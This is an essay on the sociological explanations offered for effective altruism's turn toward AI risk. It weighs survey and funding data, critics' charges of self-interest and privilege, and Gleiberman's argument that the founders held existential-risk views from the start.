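# Sociological explanations for effective altruism's focus on AI risk

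## Effective altruism's turn to AI risk and what would explain it

Effective altruism, which took its name in the early 2010s, is a movement of people who try to find and carry out the most effective ways of helping others. Members give part of their income to charities that researchers have vetted, choose careers for the good they expect to do in them, and debate, often online, which problems deserve the most money and work. They call this last activity cause prioritisation, and it involves comparing problems such as malaria and factory farming rather than charities working on the same problem.

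For years the public knew effective altruism mainly for mosquito nets. *Inside effective altruism*, a 2022 profile in MIT Technology Review, gives as the classic example the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets and distributes them in sub-Saharan Africa. The profile traces the movement to applied ethics, philanthropy and speculative technology. The ethics came largely from Peter Singer's utilitarianism, the philanthropy largely from newly rich technologists who wanted evidence for their giving, and the speculative technology from early research on the long-term impact of AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The institute was close to the rationalist community, a network around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong whose members wanted to reason better and worried about AI from early on.

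In this dispute, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and excludes harms such as biased software or lost jobs. It is one kind of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many who rank it first are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority (for strong longtermists, the overriding one). But someone who expects such an AI within ten years could worry about it for the sake of people alive today, without being a longtermist.

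The case for AI as a cause rests on three quantities that effective altruists multiply together: a problem's scale (the good done by solving a given fraction of it), its tractability (the fraction that a given percentage increase in resources would solve) and its neglectedness (the percentage increase that one more dollar or worker represents). On scale, a catastrophe that killed everyone would end some eight billion lives, so even a 1% chance of one means an expected loss of 80 million, not counting later generations. On neglectedness, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, so a hundred recruits would still enlarge the field by nearly a tenth. The case is weakest on tractability. 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers adviser, argues in *We're shifting our strategic approach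 to focus more on AGI* that people can still influence the technology before laws and norms settle. But its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) accepts as fair the objection that work outside AI remains much more tractable, and replies that urgency and importance outweigh the difference.

### The shift in outline

The movement's oldest organisations dealt with poverty. GiveWell, founded in 2007, looked for charities with strong evidence behind them. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asked people to pledge a tenth of their income, at first to fight poverty in poor countries. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012. That year William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that newcomers tended to start out concerned about poverty or animals and often came to accept the arguments for reducing existential risk. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic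 ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) cites this remark to support her claim that AI was on the agenda from the start and that no real shift took place.

The movement's institutions took up AI risk early. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became the movement's largest funder. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first funding for AI safety to 2015, and Gleiberman records that it had made the subject a priority by 2016. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016.

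Ordinary members took longer to turn to AI risk. The EA Survey has asked them since 2015 how much priority each cause should get, and global health and poverty was clearly ahead in the first year. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the 2024 round by Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, describes poverty as dominating the early surveys. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020. After that, ratings for climate change and mental health fell, while those for AI risk and animal welfare kept rising. By 2024 AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty, and about 70% of respondents rated each of them a top or near-top priority. Slightly more respondents called AI risk the top priority (35%, against 30% for global health and poverty).

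The most visible step came on 20 March 2025, when *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. 80,000 Hours's main reasons were that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that few people were working on the risks. It would keep its older material online but do little or no research into careers in unrelated causes. It said that its values had not changed and that it was applying the same principles to a changed world. It also called the move a bet that might not pay off.

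80,000 Hours has continued to narrow its focus to AI. Its *Half-year update* announced two new chapters on AI for the 2026 edition of its career guide, including one on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept junior jobs in those fields, largely because people may learn skills in them that they can later use on AI.

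### Where AI comes first and where it does not

AI has come close to taking over effective altruism's careers advice, but among the movement's leaders it is only the largest of several priorities. Critics and defenders alike often write as though it had taken over the whole movement. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of the movement's organisers said how it should divide its financial resources over five years. On average they gave AI the largest share, 26.8%, ahead of global health at 15.7% and farm animals at 14.7%. Individual answers for AI ran from about 5% to about 45%, and respondents leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas. A year earlier, a differently worded question to a different set of invitees had produced an average of 47% for AI, so both figures should be treated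 with caution. AI's share in 2024 was also about what leaders had given it in 2019, whereas global health's had risen from roughly 11% to 16%, so whatever turned the leaders towards AI had mostly taken effect by 2019.

*New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* found that the spending leaders thought ideal roughly matched the causes that highly engaged members ranked first. The wider membership is more evenly divided. Survey respondents who were asked in 2024 to split the movement's resources gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals.

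The claim that AI risk dominates effective altruism fits the movement's funding least well. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that the movement's giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, and roughly divided the total by cause with help from an AI model.

| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
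|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | ~50% | ~30% | ~10% | ~5% |
| Coefficient Giving alone | ~35% | ~50% | ~10% | – |
| All except Coefficient Giving | ~70% | ~10% | ~5% | ~10% |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | ~40% | ~20% | ~10% | ~20% |

Global catastrophic risks include pandemics and nuclear war, so AI's share of the total must be below 30%. The whole category's share is growing, up from about 20% in 2024. The spending is also very concentrated. Half of Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion, or about $500 million, went to these risks. That is about five-sixths of the roughly $600 million that all the organisations together spent on them.

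The same funder pays for a lot of work on poverty and animals. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants that year to improve the lives of people and farm animals. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and nearly as much in the first half of 2026.

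Claims that AI is crowding out funding for the poor also need care because the totals depend on which funders are counted. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) initially observed that longtermist causes were reducing funding for global health and that overall grants had fallen since 2022, but stopped endorsing some of these observations after adding figures from more funders. Many donors to evidence-based health charities have no tie to the movement.

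The movement's job market falls somewhere between its funding and its careers advice in how much it focuses on AI. *Effective altruism jobs*, a board on the movement's main website, listed 291 openings in June 2026. It tagged 107 of them as AI safety and policy, 92 as global health and development, 35 as animal welfare and 25 as biosecurity, and some openings had more than one tag. On 80,000 Hours' job board, about 88% of users since the 2025 change have clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant jobs.

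An explanation therefore has to account for a partial shift toward AI, not a takeover. By about 2016, a movement known for malaria nets had leaders who put AI first. Over the next eight years its members moved the same way, but only until AI tied for their top priority. The movement's main careers adviser came to prioritize AI much more than either group did.

### The candidate causes

A sociological explanation attributes a group's belief to its members, networks, money or interests rather than to the reasons for the belief. Critics have offered several such explanations for effective altruism's focus on AI risk. These are easy to confuse, but they can be distinguished by stating each as a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

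One possible explanation is that members favor AI risk because it serves their interests or is familiar to them. A cause that needs programmers and philosophers gives them good jobs and some standing, and people who work with computers can easily picture a danger from computers. Familiarity can produce this focus even without self-interest, because it makes some dangers more vivid than others. If this explanation is right, a movement of nurses and agronomists would have heard the same arguments and ranked AI lower.

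A founder effect is the lasting influence of a group's first members on what it later believes. Gleiberman traces the movement to online forums including LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, where some leading voices were transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Founders can shape a group long after they leave, through its reading lists and its standards for a good argument. On this account, today's members, whatever their occupations, would believe something else if different people had started the movement.

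Selection can shift a movement's average view without anyone changing their mind, if people who already fear AI join and people who find the idea silly leave. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 57% of respondents thought it at least probable that they would have got involved even if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Almost a third thought it more likely that they would not have, so selection could have had a considerable effect.

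Selective recruitment cannot explain the whole shift, because many members changed causes after they joined. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% had done so, and that 54% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Socialisation would produce such changes, as members take on the views of the people around them out of deference, friendship or a wish to be taken seriously. On this account, the same person would have ended up caring mostly about farm animals if she had joined a local group that did.

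Funding can shift a movement's focus without changing anyone's beliefs. A donor who pays for AI research creates jobs in it, people fill them, and the movement's visible work shifts toward AI. Beliefs may follow, since few people go on thinking that their own job is a mistake. If this explanation is right, the movement would look different today had Moskovitz and Tuna preferred another cause.

The remaining explanation is persuasion, which defenders favour. On this account, members met an argument, tested it, watched AI improve and changed their minds because the reasons were good. Without those reasons, the same people, with the same friends and donors, would have stayed with malaria nets. Alexander Berger, who ran Coefficient Giving's work on global health before he became its chief executive, writes in the 2025 letter that he was initially sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable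 as his colleagues thought. Year after year he half expected progress to slow, and it did not. Evidence seems to have changed his mind, though he was also surrounded throughout by colleagues who already held the view.

A hypothetical computer science student joins a university effective altruism group in 2017 because she wants to give to the poor. The group's reading list includes a chapter on AI risk that someone from the rationalist community recommended years before. She has trained a small neural network, so the chapter makes more sense to her than the one on soil-transmitted worms. The older students she most admires talk mostly about AI risk. She looks for a flaw in the argument for several weeks, finds none, and spends the summer on a grant-funded research project. Her flatmate, who joined on the same evening, thinks the subject is science fiction and stops coming. She marks AI as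 the top priority in the group's next survey, which he does not fill in.

Every candidate explanation has a part in that story, and accepting one does not rule out the others. Her concern about AI may have required both the argument and the reading list that introduced her to it. The flatmate's departure raised the group's average concern about AI without changing anyone's opinion. Her own account, that the argument convinced her, could be accurate and still leave out why she was reading that chapter. Critics and defenders disagree about what would have happened if the reading list, the admired friends and the summer grant had all concerned nuclear war. If she would have settled on that cause just as firmly, her surroundings explain her choice. The argument explains it if she would have come across the case for AI later, compared the two and switched.

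## The claim that technologists chose a technologist's problem

In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended effective altruism's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He knew the movement mainly for bed nets and cage-free eggs, and was worried to find that most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he called the movement "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and wrote that its ideas increasingly reflected the "class position and interests" of its members. At the risk of overgeneralising, he said, people with computer science degrees had convinced one another that computer science research would do the most good.

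Several people at the conference told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" beside human extinction. They were drawing on an estimate by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose *Superintelligence* was then the best-known book on AI risk. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each if people spread to other solar systems and learned to run human minds on computers. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any number of lives saved today. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Matthews in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), but he discussed only the tiny probabilities and not the demographics.

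Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a related charge the next year in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She called the warnings from Bostrom and prominent technologists such as Elon Musk a distraction from software that might already be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them a machine predator was the biggest threat. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) gives examples of such harm. Software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black people twice as often as white people, and Google showed women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs.

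Maciej Cegłowski, who works in the technology industry himself, made a humorous version of this claim in a Zagreb talk, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Much of the talk disputes the argument for AI risk directly, for example by pointing out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. Cegłowski then asks his audience to look at the believers. If strangers in robes came to the door to announce a UFO, he says, a sensible person would take note of the robes, however good the argument. In his view, the equivalent warning signs for AI risk are the hope of immortality, the appeals for money, the rich men who think they are Batman, and the delight in long chains of reasoning that no experiment could check. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse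 a religion in disguise?* (2026) retells the talk with approval.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI, directed this criticism at effective altruism by name. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argues that the ideology of an "overwhelmingly white male group", based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, now drives AI research and has started a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She objects chiefly to the group's influence, and that objection could be sound whatever first drew the group to AI.

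### What the charge predicts

These critics conflate three explanations: self-interest, familiarity and what might be called exemption. Evidence against one may not count against the others, so it helps to state what we would expect to see if each were true.

If self-interest explains why effective altruists prioritize AI risk, enthusiasm for the cause should be strongest among people who could work on it, grow as the number of jobs grows, and be weak among programmers who will never hold one. Effective altruists should also prefer remedies that employ people like them, such as technical research, to remedies that would slow the industry down.

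Programmers have seen software follow its instructions exactly and still not do what they wanted, so a story about a powerful machine with badly specified goals immediately sounds plausible to them. If this familiarity contributes to concern about AI risk, programmers in the movement who don't intend to work on AI safety should still rank the risk high, and microbiologists in the movement should lean towards pandemics. Programmers outside the movement should also share the worry about AI, which is a demanding test.

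Crawford's explanation is that people who don't face poverty or prejudice have few dangers to fear for themselves, and a machine that kills everyone is one of them. If so, wealth, race and sex should affect concern about AI risk more than occupation does. A rich lawyer should worry about as much as a rich programmer, and a poor programmer should worry less than either. Well-off people should also be drawn to work on nuclear war and pandemics, which threaten them too.

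### Who the members are

Matthews was roughly right about the membership. Of the 2,078 people who answered the movement's own survey in 2024, 68.8% were men and 75% were white. Their median age was 31. Among the 1,652 who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and only 7.3% called themselves libertarian, which doesn't fit well with the picture of a Silicon Valley club. Nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement, because there is no list of effective altruists to compare it with. Less committed members probably answer less often.

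The best figures on computing are from the 2019 survey, in which Rethink Charity asked people which fields they had at least three years' work experience or graduate study in. Software engineering was the most common, at 27.2% of the 1,206 who answered (33% of men and 10% of women), compared with 17.7% for management and 16.7% for maths and statistics. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, found that members had most often studied computer science and maths, with economics third and philosophy fifth.

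It is very unusual for more than a quarter of the people in a movement to have a background in software. But "dominated by tech industry workers" is an overstatement, at least for the movement as a whole, though a conference at Google in Mountain View will have drawn more of them than a meeting in Berlin. Software is also a broad field, and only 8.5% of the same respondents had experience in machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI. Just 1%, or 13 people, had experience in technical AI safety.

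### Self-interest

Robert Wiblin, who had also spoken at the 2015 conference, published the most direct reply to the computer-science charge that December. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin 2015) argues that belief in AI risk was unattractive. He writes that most people who worried about AI in the early days, himself included, felt helpless. They saw no clear route to a solution, doubted that one existed, and thought themselves unqualified to look for it. Many readers of the arguments became anxious and despondent. The belief spread anyway, he thought, because the case in Bostrom's book was so hard to rebut.

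This argument is weaker than it looks, because frightening beliefs can be attractive. Predictions of the end of the world have always found followers. Cegłowski complained that AI risk gives a small group of clever people the job of saving the universe, and people can enjoy having such an important job even if they expect to fail.

Wiblin makes a stronger point when he says that nearly everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to use their skills on something else, such as poverty or factory farming. They did not need a new cause to feel useful. He was describing his acquaintances, but the 2019 survey supports him on programmers. Among members who planned to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, 42% had a background in software engineering. The movement already had a role for its programmers, who could save lives in Malawi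 by donating from a good salary at a technology company. In 2015 the money in computing was in those companies and hardly at all in AI safety, so a programmer choosing a cause out of self-interest would have done better to keep donating to malaria charities.

Rethink Charity's figures on who wanted to work for the movement support the same conclusion. Software engineers made up 35% of members with no interest in a job at an effective altruist organisation, against 21% of those who had not yet held such a job but had applied or planned to apply for one. The comparison is rough because some AI safety jobs are outside those organisations, but it shows that the movement's programmers disproportionately expected to earn their living elsewhere.

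Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation of how AI came onto the agenda, but a better one of what came afterwards. The field now has more than a thousand full-time workers, a careers adviser recommends it above all others, and many of its jobs are in policy or management and require no programming. However large a part donors played in creating that job market, its existence gave people an ordinary reason to find the arguments appealing. Self-interest need not be financial, either. Cegłowski said that AI risk was fun to think about, and Wiblin's reply gives no reason to doubt that.

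### Familiarity

Wiblin was the first to point out a factual problem with Matthews's sentence about computer science majors. He wrote that the early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several disciplines. He had been studying genetics and economics when he began to worry about AI. Computer scientists came to share the concern later and were, if anything, more resistant to it than people in neighbouring fields.

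Ryan Carey had made a similar point within days of the Vox article, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015), which went through the best-known names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had wanted to build AI but had to switch to making it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher. Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he took up the problem during a sabbatical. Yudkowsky and Russell are awkward cases for the view that people believe what suits them, because both had reason to hope that AI was harmless.

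Some programmers also prioritised other causes. Jeff Kaufman argued for putting poverty first at the same 2015 conference, and published the talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). Swarthmore College's *Software Engineer Jeff Kaufman '08 on Effective Altruism* describes him as an honours graduate in computer science and linguistics who had worked at Google. One case proves little about programmers on average, but it does show that a programmer could hear the arguments at the conference that alarmed Matthews and not be persuaded.

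Even a strong correlation between computing and concern about AI would be hard to read. A commenter on Carey's reply mentioned people who had moved into computer science from other fields because they had come to fear AI. To a survey, someone like that looks the same as a programmer who fears AI because she programs. (Whether background predicts priorities at all is a question for the later surveys.)

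So familiarity with computers cannot fully explain the focus on AI risk, since most people who had it in 2015 were not alarmed. Familiarity with abstract reasoning fits much better. Mathematicians, philosophers and some programmers are comfortable with long abstract arguments and willing to accept a strange conclusion if they can find no fault in the steps. Rethink Priorities listed computer science, maths and philosophy, in that order, as the subjects that members had most often studied as of 2018. One would expect people with these backgrounds to take seriously a danger that, at the time, was supported only by argument. Most aid workers and doctors trust precedent and field trials, and neither was yet available for AI risk.

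Cegłowski made a similar argument. He thought that very intelligent people might be unusually easy to convert, and that people who reach preposterous conclusions by abstract reasoning should not be running a culture. He also thought that believers were modelling the machine on themselves. Bostrom's book lists six abilities that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategising, hacking and economic productivity, and Cegłowski thought the list resembled the ambitions of a Silicon Valley founder. He compared believers to nine-year-olds in a tent who frighten themselves with their own shadows.

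But familiarity with a field can also help people recognize its dangers. Cegłowski opened his talk with the physicists of 1945, who asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He called it a legitimate concern, and only physicists could have thought of it or done the calculation that resolved it. Wiblin used nuclear weapons to make the opposite case, writing that the first people to see the danger must have been close to the relevant physics and that this was no reason to doubt them.

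Wiblin went further and argued that the charge would fail even if the facts behind it were true. If chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were worried about AI and computer scientists were not, he argued, nobody would find that more persuasive, even though chefs have nothing to gain. A critic who dismisses worried experts as self-serving and worried outsiders as ignorant ensures that no one's opinion can count. Carey similarly said that people who work on AI risk can't win.

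The reply works against a critic who does both. A more careful critic can ask for concern among experts who were not already part of the movement and who stand to lose if the danger is real. Russell came close to meeting that standard in 2015, and whether many others have followed him is an empirical question. Wiblin also conceded that refuting one charge of bias does not make a belief true. He named a bias that he thought more likely to mislead people worried about AI, which is the recurring belief that one lives at the hinge of history. He added that biases push in both directions and that citing them achieves little without evidence of their size.

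### Exemption

Crawford's mechanism is hard to apply to effective altruism, because its members were just as comfortable when they founded GiveWell and bought mosquito nets. If they had cared only about what could still hurt them, they would not have done either. Malaria and factory farming do not threaten a software engineer in Oakland, yet poverty and farm animals are the causes that AI has had to compete with inside the movement.

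Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism relied on this record when they answered Matthews in 2015. They said many effective altruists still thought global poverty was the most pressing problem, and they named four organisations, including GiveWell, that focused broadly on the developing world. They added that the conference had also featured a Google executive who directed $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy. People focused on AI were a minority, they said, and calling poverty a rounding error was indefensible. They described the movement as a "big tent" with room for many causes, and said it should do more about its lack of diversity and its tendency to congratulate itself.

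The reply that only a minority of effective altruists focused on AI was a fair description of 2015, and members' answers to that year's survey support it. But it disputed only how many members focused on AI and did not offer another explanation for why they did. The minority has since grown until AI drew level with global health, which makes the reply less convincing.

Changes in the membership also fit the exemption explanation poorly. Between 2017 and 2024, the white share of survey respondents fell from 88.5% to 75%, and the share of men fell from 71.8% to 68.8%. If privilege drove the concern about AI, ratings for AI should have fallen slightly over those years, but they rose. This is weak evidence at most, because much else changed in the period, above all AI itself.

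Exemption does better on the question Crawford was actually asking, which was why distant catastrophe got the attention and the money rather than the biased software already in use. Very few effective altruists are likely to have been refused bail on an algorithm's advice, and that probably affected which of AI's harms they noticed. Effective altruists answer that they rank problems by scale and that extinction is larger, but that answer comes more easily to someone the software has never harmed. Matthews called this "intellectual blinders", a phrase that better describes overlooking one problem than deciding to rank another first.

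### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews later withdrew his main conclusion. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), posted to the movement's forum on 15 April 2026, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". At the 2015 conference he had met several people whose bet on AI he thought was a bad one. One was Chris Olah, who later more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Another was Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy and now responsible for the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A third was Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, who later founded the safety group Redwood Research. Their work also shows that Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk to string theory does not describe the field today, because researchers now run experiments on the systems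 they worry about.

He says he was mistaken to assume that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, insurers and banks would be reacting to it. They turned out to be poor forecasters or not much interested in forecasting. He was also prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism. In 2015 the case for powerful AI rested on reasoning and extrapolation, which he still considers risky methods, but he thinks they worked "shockingly well" in this instance. He now gives more weight to the same circle's forecasts, and notes that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, predicted the course of AI in 2025 very accurately, with their errors mostly coming from underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

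Matthews discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, so his own argument about class position and interests could be applied to him. But most of his evidence is the progress of AI since 2015, which does not depend on who employs him. He retracts his dismissal of the technology, but says he was not wrong merely for failing to share these people's exact view of the dangers, on which they disagreed among themselves. He says nothing about the computer science majors who convinced each other. He could have been right that their training made them receptive and wrong that it misled them.

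## The claim that AI risk came with the founders

In two papers from April 2023, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy, argues that effective altruism's founders cared about existential risk, and AI in particular, before the movement had a name. She also argues that they used poverty to attract recruits. Matthews, by contrast, assumed in 2015 that technologists had joined a charity movement and changed its focus. Several of the founders Gleiberman discusses were philosophy students, so if she is right, critics are wrong to blame programmers for the focus on AI risk.

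She argues that the founders held these views early, that they presented something different to the public, and that the movement's present priorities follow from those early views. She has very good evidence for the first claim, mixed evidence for the second and little for the third.

She spent four years observing the movement online without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts, most of them written between 2006 and 2022, and based her first paper on 4,836 of them. About a quarter of those came from three forums: 849 from the Effective Altruism Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. The rest included strategy documents, tax forms, grant databases, podcasts and prominent members' blogs. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages. She did no interviews, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on speaking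 to outsiders and she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another.

The method works well for dates, since a forum post from 2007 isn't distorted by hindsight, but less well for motives. She gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about outreach, so her sample was bound to contain a lot of talk about presentation. She also quotes members without counting how many agreed with them.

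### What the founders believed before 2012

Her clearest case is Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which runs the movement's best-known pledge to fight poverty. Ord later wrote that he thought Nick Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, about four years before Ord came up with the idea of Giving What We Can. By 2004 the two had written a paper defending human enhancement. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped create the new group's first logo.

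Jason Matheny connects the two causes even more closely. Ord credits him with the idea of comparing charities by the measures public health researchers use, which became central to the movement's work on poverty. By 2006 Matheny was also arguing that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations.

Others in the circle held similar views. Carl Shulman, whom Gleiberman counts among the movement's most influential thinkers, posted an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that she calls virtually identical to today's longtermism. Wiblin, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2013 to 2015, had blogged about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas since 2009. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can at Rutgers University in 2010. He was already discussing existential risk that June, though in press interviews from 2010 and 2011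 he appeared as a young man who gave his money to poor people abroad. In 2011 he won a competition at Bostrom's institute with an essay on existential risk. His 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, became a founding text of longtermism.

On 4 June 2012, in a Felicifia discussion about donating to the four-month-old Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill made his remark about newcomers coming to accept the arguments for reducing existential risk. Ten years later he told readers of the New York Times that he had at first been unmoved by concern for unknown future people, and he described his book on longtermism as the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. These statements do not quite contradict each other, since he could have thought existential risk a respectable cause in 2012 without ranking it first. But anyone who learned the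 movement's history from the book's publicity would have thought its leaders came to these ideas much later than they did.

The evidence is much weaker for GiveWell, which was founded in New York by two people outside the Oxford circle. Gleiberman quotes one of them, Holden Karnofsky, telling his board in January 2013 that he had never thought evidence was the only path to doing the most good, but that remark wasn't about AI. She cites several posts for Open Philanthropy's adoption of AI as a priority in 2016, including Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and AI risk was one of the three. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, so he had more influence over the movement's money than any of the Oxford philosophers, and by his own account he came to the cause late.

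### Two audiences

Gleiberman distinguishes public-facing effective altruism, a term she takes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, from what she calls core effective altruism. The public-facing version appeared in newspapers, TED talks and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015), and was about giving to the poor. The core version appeared on the forums and was about existential risk. Both used the same vocabulary, which she argues was vague enough to mean one thing to newcomers and another to committed members.

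| Phrase | For newcomers | For committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Cause neutrality | Choose malaria nets over a local animal shelter | Choose AI safety over malaria nets |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimated probabilities multiplied by the stakes |
| Who receives donations | People in very poor countries | Researchers, students and organisers within the movement |

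She says that because the words stay the same, a recruit can move from the first meaning to the second in small steps and hardly notice the change. She calls this a "credibility bridge" and describes the people who cross it as being indoctrinated rather than learning.

Some of these steps are ordinary inferences. Someone who accepts that distance in space makes no moral difference can reasonably ask whether distance in time does, and philosophers asked that question long before effective altruism began recruiting. The step from trials to estimates is different. GiveWell earned its reputation by recommending charities whose results other people could check. A guess about the probability of a catastrophe does not deserve the same trust merely because the same movement made it, so her complaint about borrowed credibility is a good one here.

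Recruitment linked the two versions. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a model of its work as a funnel, a term from marketing. A large audience enters at the top, and progressively fewer people become followers, participants, contributors and finally core members. The analysis of the movement's 2017 survey described poverty as the cause that newcomers found easiest to relate to, and AI as one that became more appealing "with time and further exposure".

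Some members saw this as a strategy. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym on Felicifia, discussed the group that became 80,000 Hours with a school student who had noticed that it talked only about saving lives. The leader replied that this was exactly right. The group should talk publicly about saving lives, let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources there once a good opportunity arose. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of the movement only for raising visibility and bringing people to "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, wrote in 2015 that their supporters should be fairly quiet about it in public.

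Yudkowsky and Alexander did not found effective altruism, though, and a pseudonymous post cannot establish what Ord or MacAskill intended. Gleiberman documents a gap between what the founders discussed on forums and what they emphasised in the press, but she does not quote any of them as saying that poverty was only a lure.

Some people inside the movement also opposed the strategy. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were writing introductions full of examples about poverty, and urged everyone to name the cause they really thought best. An anonymous former employee was disturbed by the winking about converting newcomers. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the core cared about the far future, still thought the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". By 2019 a guide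 for local groups advised them to mention the less familiar causes early, so that nobody would feel tricked.

From about 2013 to 2016 the main organisations tried to recruit from a wide audience. Then, worried that the mass media were garbling their ideas, they turned to longer conversations with a smaller number of people who already seemed sympathetic. Selecting people this way would by itself have made the core more uniform.

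Gleiberman quotes several members who joined because of the poverty charities and stayed because of existential risk, and concludes that the strategy appears to have worked. One of them wrote in 2022 that he had taken several years to be persuaded and had never felt duped. A successful funnel would produce such testimony, but so would a good argument that people had considered for a long time. To call it indoctrination, she would have to show that bad reasons would have convinced these members just as well.

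### The transhumanist line

Gleiberman's first paper starts from the founders' interest in AI. In the second, *Effective Altruism* (2023), she traces that interest to transhumanism and calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for it. She begins with the extropians, a group that formed around the philosopher Max More in the 1980s. They were libertarians, often hostile to government, who wanted new technology to free people from ageing, death and the limits of the human mind as soon as possible.

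By the late 1990s other transhumanists found this reputation a handicap. Bostrom, David Pearce and others set up new organisations to make the subject respectable among academics and policymakers. In 2002 James Hughes, one of their allies, advised transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and available to all.

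They also began to present their projects as charity. In 2002 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. The Singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, and the institute promised that reaching it would help to solve poverty, hunger and disease. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, argued in 2006 that his cause would save more lives than any other because ageing kills over 100,000 people a day. Transhumanists were therefore comparing charities by the good done per dollar five years before GiveWell existed. (Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give 2005 as the year Yudkowsky founded his institute, but its appeals from 2002 rule that out.)

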